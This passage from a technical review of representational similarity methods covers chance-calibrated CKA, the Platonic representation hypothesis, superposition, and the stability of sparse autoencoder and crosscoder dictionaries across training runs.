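or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 would become 0.17. If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to apply to all the layers at once and repeat the whole search. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best still gives inflated results.

On artificial data with no shared signal, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width, and the method produced false matches at most about 5% of the time. The correction takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA on an old graphics card.

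Shuffling does not solve the problem that Cui and colleagues found, though. It breaks the pairing between inputs, so it can detect only agreement that doesn't depend on the pairing. The similarity that both networks inherit from the same photographs disappears in the shuffled scores, so it counts as real. When Gröger and colleagues gave random networks the same inputs, the calibrated CKA was zero, but those inputs were random numbers, which lack the kind of structure photographs have.

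### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These corrections are relevant to a prominent claim. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects people perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

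Part of the evidence came from 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that more capable language models arranged the captions more like the vision models arranged the images. Their main measure was the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each image, it takes the k nearest other images in the vision model and the k nearest captions in the language model, and counts how many belong to the same image–caption pairs. If A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for pair i, the score is

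(1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

With k = 10, an image contributes 0.3 if three of its neighbours are the same in both networks. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 with n = 1,024 pairs. This chance level does not depend on layer width.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the study with 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the best layer pair for each model pair, as Huh and colleagues had done. They then calculated how strongly each similarity measure rose with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

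| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes numbers come from a smaller set of models. Calibration weakened the trend for every measure that compares the whole arrangement of inputs, but barely changed it for nearest neighbours. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, yet it still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, so choosing the best layer pair probably contributed to the trend too.

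Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry was largely an artefact. This is a little strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend. They still found that all 204 pairs of vision and language models were more similar than chance under both kinds of measure, but calibration removed most of the evidence that the overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve.

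Under a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, capable networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. RBF CKA with a small σ, which depends on distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration, which supports the claim about distances. Video models gave similar results, with nearest-neighbour agreement rising for the larger models.

### Nearest neighbours in larger samples

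In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even this weaker version. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because the set contains nothing closer. Two networks can then agree on the neighbour without agreeing on anything specific about cars. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

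They tested this with DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA, a language model, and searched for the neighbours of the same 1,024 examples in larger and larger collections. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million examples. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Even the original score of 0.135 means the two networks agreed on fewer than 1.4 of the ten neighbours on average.

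Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million examples is much harder than among 1,024, and a score of 0.008 is still far above chance. But pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept stable scores as the collections grew, so the test can still be passed. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k, the number of neighbours, to 1% of the collection, the agreement between images and text was also stable. The image and text networks therefore seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

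In the calibration results, what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may be agreement on coarse categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between language-model strength and alignment levelled off for recent models and weakened in larger collections. Allowing an image to have several valid captions lowered the scores further, though they attribute this partly to the measure, which assumes one caption per image.

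### No measure is best at everything

If CKA has so many problems, a researcher might look for a better measure. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, studied one that is easier to estimate. It uses the same centred similarity tables as CKA but subtracts one from the other instead of calculating their cosine:

CKD² = average over pairs of inputs of (Kᵢⱼ − Lᵢⱼ)².

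There is a proof that CKD² has an unbiased estimator and that CKA and the squared Procrustes distance have none. The version called unbiased CKA divides one unbiased estimate by another, but the ratio is still biased. The CKD² estimator leaves out comparisons of an input or neuron with itself, because they push the result up.

They also limit how much the estimate can vary from sample to sample. If ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where M is the number of inputs and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons recorded, the variance is at most a constant times

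CKD² ε + ε².

The formula does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so photographs need not require more samples than simpler stimuli. The smallest of the three numbers affects ε most. With 10,000 photographs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.0201, and adding more photographs would hardly reduce it. Having too few neurons is mainly a concern for brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial network.

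A better estimate doesn't change what the measure responds to. In the four-photograph example, CKD puts the layers of case A, which share both concepts, 99 times as far apart as the layers of case B, which share only one. CKA also rates the layers of case A as less similar. Xiong and colleagues say they are not recommending CKD over other measures in general.

Which measure performs best depends on the test. In Ding and colleagues' tests on language models, each of the three measures came first at least once. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well four measures separate families of vision models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Each measure's score was the gap between the average similarity within a family and the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored highest (3.95), followed by soft matching of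 individual neurons (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). They did not test CKA. The ranking also depends on the assumption that networks of the same family should be more alike, which may not always be true.

For this reason, the ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues judges similarity measures by two kinds of standard. In some tests, a good measure should show larger differences between networks whose predictions differ more. In others, the researchers train groups of networks to be alike within each group and different between groups, and a good measure should recover the groups. Gröger and colleagues cite ReSi among several recent evaluations showing that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions.

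### Checks before reporting a score

Suppose a researcher finds a linear CKA of 0.8 between the middle layers of two bird networks. Several checks would make this number easier to interpret:

- Use enough photographs, and repeat the calculation on random subsets. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA settled at about 10,000 ImageNet images, but RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median distance needed 30,000.
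- Report the calibrated score along with the raw one. If the photographs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to preserve those groups, because the method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable.
- Calculate the same score for two untrained networks, and for two networks that differ only in their random seeds. If the untrained pair also scores 0.8, the result says little about what the bird networks have learned.
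- Leave out the photographs with the largest activations and see whether the score changes much.
- Calculate the score separately within narrow categories, for example using only gulls.
- Add a measure that gives more weight to weak directions, such as Procrustes. If the two disagree, look at which components cause the disagreement before choosing between them.
- If the claim is about what the networks do, compare their behaviour too, including on photographs unlike those they trained on.

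## Do layer scores and concept comparisons agree on the same networks?

Testing whether the two kinds of measure agree requires applying both to the same layers, and few researchers have done so. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* warns that layers with high CKA can encode different features, and that layers with low CKA can support related ones. Most of the evidence is less direct. Some researchers compute the same score on a layer's activations and on the concept strengths that an SAE extracts from them. Others compute the layer score on inputs chosen to isolate a concept.

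### Shared features that a score can miss

Superposition is one reason to expect layer scores and concept comparisons to disagree, because two networks can store the same features in different mixtures. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether this makes networks look less alike than they are. They used linear regression and two scores that pair up single neurons, but did not test CKA or RSA.

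Their main pairing score, soft matching, averages the correlations between paired neurons. Suppose each neuron in A responds to one feature, and each neuron in B mixes three independent features equally. The best pairs then correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if the two layers contain the same features.

Longon and colleagues first trained pairs of toy networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, starting from different random weights. The trained weights show directly which features each network stores and how it mixes them. The two networks in a pair mixed their shared features differently, and almost no neuron in one had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. The researchers then trained a separate SAE on each network. Matching the SAE entries instead of the neurons raised scores sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered them for those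 with 8 neurons, probably because the two networks in those pairs had stored few of the same features.

The results for real networks were less uniform. Longon and colleagues compared a pair of ResNet-50s and a pair of ViT-B/16s, with the networks in each pair trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. SAEs raised the matching score at both transformer layers tested and at the deeper ResNet layer, but lowered it at the intermediate ResNet layer. The researchers suggest that features in that layer are already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors lower the score more than any further separation raises it.

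Pairing scores also fall when one layer is a rotation of the other, so a rise after applying SAEs does not prove superposition. Linear regression does not have this problem. One network's SAE entries generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, which is consistent with superposition. But regression did worse with SAE entries on both sides than with neurons on both sides in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks.

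Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extended the argument to CKA. Suppose two networks store the same n features, and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Let Gᵢⱼ be the dot product of the directions for features i and j in network A, and Hᵢⱼ the same for B. With enough inputs,

CKA ≈ Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² √Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ²).

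The CKA score depends on which features the networks store and on whether the same features overlap in both. If two networks store the same n features, each using independent random directions in m neurons, CKA is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features, that is 0.33 for 500 neurons and 0.09 for 100.

Liu and colleagues found in simulations that superposition can even make networks that share fewer features score higher than networks that share more. By the same estimate, two 800-neuron networks that share only half of their 1,000 features score about 0.22, compared with about 0.17 for two 200-neuron networks that share all 1,000.

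This proves that superposition can lower CKA, but not that it lowers CKA much in trained networks, which may arrange their features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues used only linear regression to compare real networks, DINO and CLIP. SAE entries from one network usually predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. But the researchers had trained the SAEs jointly, partly to rebuild each network's activations from the other's entries, which gave the entries an advantage in this test.

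In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared 30 representations of captioned photographs, some from image models and some from text models, and trained an SAE on each. Two representations usually shared more nearest neighbours when they used SAE entries instead of activations, especially if one came from images and the other from text. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of image models or pairs of text models.

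MAE, one of the vision transformers, scored unusually low against the other models, but this gap largely disappeared with the SAE entries. This fits the earlier RSVC result, in which DINO and MAE shared most of their concepts.

Unmixing may not explain the whole improvement, though. Bangachev and colleagues discarded SAE entries that were active on more than 10% of the inputs. They also found that subtracting the average activation from the original representations raised the score for every pair. Some of the gain could therefore come from removing what all the inputs have in common. CKA already subtracts the average, so its scores might improve less.

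### Differences that CKA blurs

The two methods could also disagree in the opposite way, with a high layer score for layers that have different concepts. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this in real networks. The paper applies the cluster-based score of Vielhaben and colleagues to language models and compares it with CKA on the same 5,000 tokens.

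For their test, they assumed that a layer should be most similar to one directly before or after it. They also measured how many standard deviations that neighbour's score was above the layer's average. The results are averages over nine models.

| Measure | Closest layer is a neighbour | Neighbour's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97.8% | 1.29 |
| RBF CKA | 100% | 1.71 |
| 512 principal components treated as concepts | 98.3% | 1.87 |
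| Concept clusters | 99.7% | 2.52 |

The measures almost always agree on which layers are closest, but the concept score separates a layer's neighbours from other layers more sharply. In Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers, linear CKA showed two large blocks and almost no detail from layer 6 onwards, where the concept score showed more structure.

The score based on principal components also showed it, even though its concepts are straight directions, so curved clusters can't be the only reason for the difference. More likely, a few strong directions dominate linear CKA, as they did in the large ResNets. RBF CKA, which is less sensitive to such directions, was also less uniform. Removing the strongest direction and recalculating linear CKA would test this explanation.

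A sharper contrast between layers does not prove that their concepts differ, because two layers can score higher just because the clustering left out the same tokens in both. In a typical layer, it left more than half of the tokens outside any concept, and the score's formula counts two such tokens as perfectly alike.

The concept score can also be high when individual concepts are poorly matched. Specht and colleagues compared successive training stages of Tulu-3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and all the scores were above 0.8. But when they matched individual concepts at layer 15 between two of the stages, one of the best matches paired "name beginnings" with "equality symbols".

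The concept score was high between Qwen3 models of different sizes and much lower between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Specht and colleagues did not compare it with CKA for these pairs. A LessWrong post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports CKA for smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The bias-corrected scores between families peaked at about 0.2 and averaged 0.05 to 0.1. Both measures therefore seem to show that these families differ, although nobody has shown this by applying both to the same pair of models on the same text.

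### Restricting CKA to one concept

Another approach is to isolate one concept before computing CKA. *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures* (Gao, 2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as code versus ordinary language. It subtracts a model's activations for one input from its activations for the other, then compares these differences between models. Whatever the two inputs have in common cancels out and can't raise the score.

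Gao tested six kinds of concept. For five, the method distinguished agreement about the concept from general similarity (p ≤ 0.017), which ordinary CKA could not do. For the sixth, safety, the result was only suggestive (p = 0.08). For all six, geometric agreement between models was moderate, but the concept transferred from one model to another almost perfectly.

These two results are compatible because a concept can transfer between models without the broader similarity that CKA measures. If a concept shifts every input by roughly the same vector, a single direction is enough to detect it or add it. CKA normally subtracts the average, which would remove this common shift and leave only the variation between examples. Two models could then agree on the concept's direction and still get a moderate CKA score. Gao therefore recommends the method for finding unusual model families, not for predicting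 how well a concept will transfer.

Independent evidence also suggests that concepts transfer easily between models. Researchers can push a language model's output towards a concept by adding a steering vector to its activations. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that a simple linear map carried these vectors from one model to another, and that the same map worked for different concepts.

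*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) rotates one model's space to fit another's, then compares the two models on where each concept lies and on the displacement from one concept to another. It reports a similar gap between the position and displacement results.

| Models compared | Similarity of positions | Similarity of displacements |
|---|---|---|
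| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Part of the gap arises because one model's concepts are all shifted in nearly the same direction relative to the other's. Using displacements cancels this shift, and so does the centring in CKA, so the low position scores don't imply that CKA would be low too.

### Transformers and state-space models

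CKA can also change a great deal when the text covers a narrower topic. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers with state-space models, which summarise the text so far in a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier word. In the transformers, one direction accounts for a large share of the variance in activations, while the state-space models spread it much more evenly. To stop that direction from dominating CKA, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz rescaled each model's activations to vary equally in every direction over general text.

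The main comparison was between Pythia-1.4B, a transformer, and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model. CKA was much lower on about 10,000 tokens of general text than on sentences about a single relation, such as people's occupations or countries' official languages. The rescaling did not cause this gap, since the average scores without it were still 0.52 for general text and 0.78 for single-relation sentences.

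Other results suggest that the two models encode much the same facts. Classifiers restricted to the same small number of directions recovered the facts about equally well from both. A 2025 study by Wang, Ge and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found highly similar features in the two architectures. Even on general text, each token's ten nearest neighbours were largely the same in both models. CKA on general text seems to reflect differences in overall geometry that matter little for these facts.

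The high scores within relations are harder to interpret. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz recorded activations at the word that completes each fact, such as "Europe" in a sentence about continents. Since there are few continents, many inputs end with the same word, and the high CKA scores may mainly show that both models distinguish "Europe" from "Asia".

Sample size could also contribute. CKA is higher by chance when there are fewer inputs, so a relation with far fewer examples than the general text would get an inflated score. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz showed that their scores were stable across random samples, but that does not rule out this bias.

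### Concept words in 23 language models

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 language models from six families in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, using a version of CKA corrected for small samples. In their study, a concept is the meaning of a word, not a component of a layer's activity.

In one test, researchers compared how each model represented each of 40 words in 100 Wikipedia passages. In another, they compared about 300 words placed in identical prompts, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of" followed by the word. For most pairs of models, CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching depths in both tests. When the researchers scrambled which words went with which prompts, the similarity fell substantially, so the models were not just responding to the same words.

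Hu and colleagues then examined how each prompt shifts a word's representation, using about 1,000 words. To predict a new word's shift in Llama-3.1-8B, they found words whose shifts in Qwen2.5-7B were similar to that word's, then averaged those words' shifts in Llama, giving more weight to closer matches. The predictions were better than chance for both the size and the direction of the shift, and the method also worked for two other target models. This result is more specific than a high CKA because the method predicts each word's shift. But the method still relies on similarities between inputs, so it isn't an independent test of whether the models contain the same SAE features.

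These scores of 0.7 are far above the 0.05 to 0.2 in the LessWrong post, although both studies used corrected versions of CKA on models from overlapping families. The studies differed in model size and inputs. A list of distinct words in fixed prompts varies mainly in meaning, while ordinary text also varies in grammar, position and punctuation.

The dog-breed comparison in *Dogs aren't Cars* showed that narrowing the set of inputs does not always raise CKA. The score depends on which variation remains and on whether the networks represent it similarly.

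### Four possible outcomes

Two layers can have a high or low layer score, and they may or may not share most of their concepts. The evidence is stronger for some of these four combinations than for others.

| | Concepts shared | Concepts not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **High layer score** | Real: neighbouring layers of one language model; concept words in different language models | Constructed: case B of the four photographs. Nearest real case: later layers of Qwen3-8B |
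| **Low layer score** | Constructed for CKA: case A and simulated superposition. Real for nearest neighbours: MAE and other vision models | Probable: Llama and Qwen, but from separate studies |

The evidence for agreement is strongest where both kinds of measure find high similarity, because Specht and colleagues applied both to the same layers. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports an SVCCA of 0.73 between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but that score was computed on matched SAE features, not whole layers, so it isn't an example of this agreement. The same is true of the similar score from Lan and colleagues.

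There is strong theoretical support for the claim that two networks can share concepts and still get a low layer score. Superposition can cause this, and so can copied or rescaled features, as *Contravariance Theory* proves for both RSA and CKA. MAE is a real example for nearest-neighbour scores. The closest real example for CKA is Pythia and Mamba, but their score of 0.52 is moderate rather than low.

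Evidence from real networks is weakest for the case where the layer score is high but some concepts are not shared. The Qwen3-8B result compares layers of one network, and its concept score shows only a sharper contrast without identifying concepts that one layer lacks. RSVC found concepts that one vision network had and another lacked, including the barbell concept, but Kondapaneni and colleagues did not report CKA for those pairs of networks.

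### Experiments that would fill the gaps

The pink-square networks from the RSVC experiments would be a good test of whether two networks can have a high layer similarity score when one has a concept the other lacks. Only one of them has a concept for the square, so the test would not depend on a dictionary method, which Kondapaneni and colleagues found can miss a known difference. A researcher would only need to compute CKA on the same activations.

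Suppose there are 200 equally common species and the square appears on 70% of the eiders, or 0.35% of all the photographs. Suppose also that the square moves a photograph's activations in a direction of its own, about as far as photographs typically lie from the average. If the two layers otherwise match and effectively use 25 directions, a rough calculation suggests that the missing concept lowers CKA by only about 0.00015 on all the photographs, but by about 0.31 on photographs of eiders alone. The experiment should therefore use both sets of photographs and vary the square's size and frequency.

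The toy networks of Longon and colleagues are the natural starting point for studying networks that share concepts but have a low CKA, because the features each one stores are already known. The researcher would then train real networks of several widths on the same data, with several random seeds for each width. If superposition lowers CKA, the narrower networks should have lower scores even when their SAE features match equally well. The researcher would need to correct the scores for chance, which raises them more in wide layers. They would also have to train two SAEs on the same network and match their entries, because a poor match there would limit how well the features of two different networks could match.

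The remaining gap is the easiest to fill because Specht and colleagues have already aligned 1,024 tokens between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Computing a chance-corrected CKA on those tokens would show whether both measures are low for this pair.

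## Are the extracted concepts stable enough to compare?

When network A's dictionary has a concept that network B's lacks, the networks themselves may differ, or the two SAEs may have divided similar activations differently. Training two SAEs on the same network isolates the second possibility, because any difference between the dictionaries then comes from the SAEs.

### Two dictionaries for one network

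In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) made this comparison on a layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had about 32,000 entries and received the same text in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the entries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the dictionary vectors and once using the encoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

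Only 42% of the entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap rose with longer training and fell when the dictionary was larger or more entries were active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of entries were stable when 64 could be active for each token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

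In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each entry recurs across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and called an entry stable if a similar vector appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 entries. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each entry.

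| SAE type | Entries active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths (L1) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type also explained the least variance. The share of unstable entries in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

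Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite order, with TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 ones. They chose the settings that gave each type its highest agreement, and their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched entries. According to Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, Paulo and Belrose have suggested that dead entries, which never become active, may explain part of the conflict. The two headline figures also conflict less than they seem to, because one is an average cosine and the other is a share of entries above 0.7.

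The instability is concentrated in certain entries. In the Pythia experiment by Song and colleagues, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest entries to 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing unstable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable entries were removed. Frequent concepts with large effects are therefore much safer to compare than rare ones.

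### The same-network control

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on network A and another, with a different seed, on B, an exact copy of A. The researcher might find that only 42% of A's concepts have a counterpart in B, and wrongly conclude that B lacks the other 58%. The overlap between two SAEs trained on the same network is therefore a rough ceiling on the overlap to expect between different networks. If that ceiling is 42%, a 40% overlap between two different networks is no evidence that they differ.

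The control is to compare each network with itself first, using the same kind of SAE, dictionary size and data, but the seeds have to differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching concepts between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

The ceiling varies too much for one study to reuse another's value. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on a one-layer model of children's stories and got an average cosine similarity of 0.9 and an SVCCA score of 0.92 between the dictionaries. Those values are weak evidence of the ceiling for their score of 0.70 between two much larger Gemma models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds whenever they report reconstruction loss.

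The control also helps interpret universal SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues reported a 23–38% overlap between jointly and separately learned concepts, which is close to the overlap Paulo and Belrose found between two ordinary SAEs. Differences between training runs could therefore explain much of the mismatch, although the two studies used different networks and matching rules.

For a single concept, the researcher needs to know how often it reappears across a model's dictionaries. Suppose A and B share a concept that turns up in 30% of each model's dictionaries. One dictionary for B will miss it 70% of the time, and ten independent dictionaries will all miss it about 3% of the time. If the concept turns up in 95% of each model's dictionaries, two independent dictionaries for B will both miss it only 0.25% of the time. Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts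 Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that six statistics from a single run predict fairly well which entries are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5.

Two entries can point in similar directions and still respond to different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compared matched entries by their effects on the network's output. Li removed one entry's contribution from a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, separately removed that of its match from another seed, and measured how each removal changed the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random dictionary vectors.

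Li also gives a cheaper version that compares the two contributions at the edited layer. Its error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two dictionary vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two entries' strengths across the inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². To bring it down to a quarter, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with the customary minimum cosine of 0.7 therefore fails even if both entries are active on exactly the same inputs. This version wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images, so many entries that other studies count as shared would probably not be interchangeable.

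### Crosscoders and concepts that seem unique to one model

A crosscoder trains one dictionary for both models, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways that the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look unique to one model.

One is shrinkage, where the crosscoder's penalty makes a concept's vector too short. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the base model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length t of it. With a penalty of weight λ, the crosscoder minimizes (s − t)² + λt, the squared error plus the penalty. The minimum is at t = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. The crosscoder can therefore assign no base-model vector to a concept that is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model, even though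 both models have it.

The penalty also doesn't favour one shared entry over two separate ones. It adds up the vector lengths in the two models, so one entry for "gull" with a vector in both models gets the same penalty as two entries with a vector in one model each. The crosscoder can therefore list "gull" twice, as a base-only concept and as a chat-only concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in the same direction.

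To detect both problems, they checked how much of each supposedly chat-only entry was present in the base model. They multiplied the entry's contribution by whatever number made it fit the base model's activations best, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 means both models have it equally. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 entries that looked chat-only failed checks of this kind. The penalty was therefore largely responsible for the clean separation into three groups that Lindsey and colleagues had seen.

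The correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't push weak vectors towards zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited places it allows. Most of the chat-only entries in the resulting crosscoder passed the checks.

An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported the new list. They added chat-specific entries to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's upper layers. At the start of replies, adding the half of the entries ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, the same ranking did not identify the entries that reduced the gap most. Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that respond to different inputs after chat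 training.

### Curved concepts

SAEs reconstruct activations by adding up directions, but some concepts lie on curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied several such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including the days of the week, which form a ring. When they gradually moved the activations from Wednesday's position to Thursday's, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

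An SAE could represent a ring with a few entries that span its plane and are active all the way around it, or with many entries that each cover a different stretch. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Rebuilding a curve took many more entries than the dimensions it occupies, and several entries covered the same stretch. For calendar years, some entries responded to the final digit, so they became active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

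Tiling can make dictionaries unstable even if each one is correct. Non-negative combinations of three vectors at 120 degrees to one another can produce every point on a ring. A second SAE could learn the same three vectors rotated by 60 degrees and reconstruct the ring equally well. But each of its vectors would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest vector in the first dictionary, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7.

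Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable entries from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another, although the individual vectors differed. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a given entry for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable entry in real models.

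If this is the cause, the researcher should compare groups of entries instead of single ones. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other, and recovered known curves, such as those for temperature and colour. The cosine between dictionary vectors did not reveal these groups. They regard grouping as a workaround, because many entries respond to several unrelated things and blur the groups.

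### Dictionary size, reconstruction error and names

The researcher also has to choose how many concepts to extract. In artificial data with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 dictionary entries. Each dictionary matched the true features well, at 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77, because the duplicates differed between runs. With 800 true features and only 80 entries, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows the true number of features in a real network, and it may differ between the two networks being compared. Using the same dictionary size for both could then make one look less stable, or make it seem to lack concepts that didn't fit in its dictionary.

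A concept can also be missing because the dictionary leaves out part of the activations. Minder and colleagues closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over full replies by using all the entries in their crosscoder together. They closed slightly more by instead transferring the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild. At the start of replies, the dictionary closed far more of the gap than the leftover part did, so the loss depends on which part of the reply is measured.

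An entry's description is a weak check on whether the entry is stable. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to describe what each entry responds to, then scored how well the description predicted the entry's activity. The description of one entry, for articles and other common words in legal text, scored 0.91 out of 1, yet the entry's best match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some descriptions still scored highly, although few of the entries were stable. Top examples do carry some information. In the study by Dhimoila and colleagues, volunteers who saw only top examples picked the right match more often for well-aligned concepts than for poorly aligned ones.

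### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) sort the activations into 32,000 clusters and require each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small departures. They measured stability as the average cosine between matched vectors from different runs on DINOv2.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
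|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

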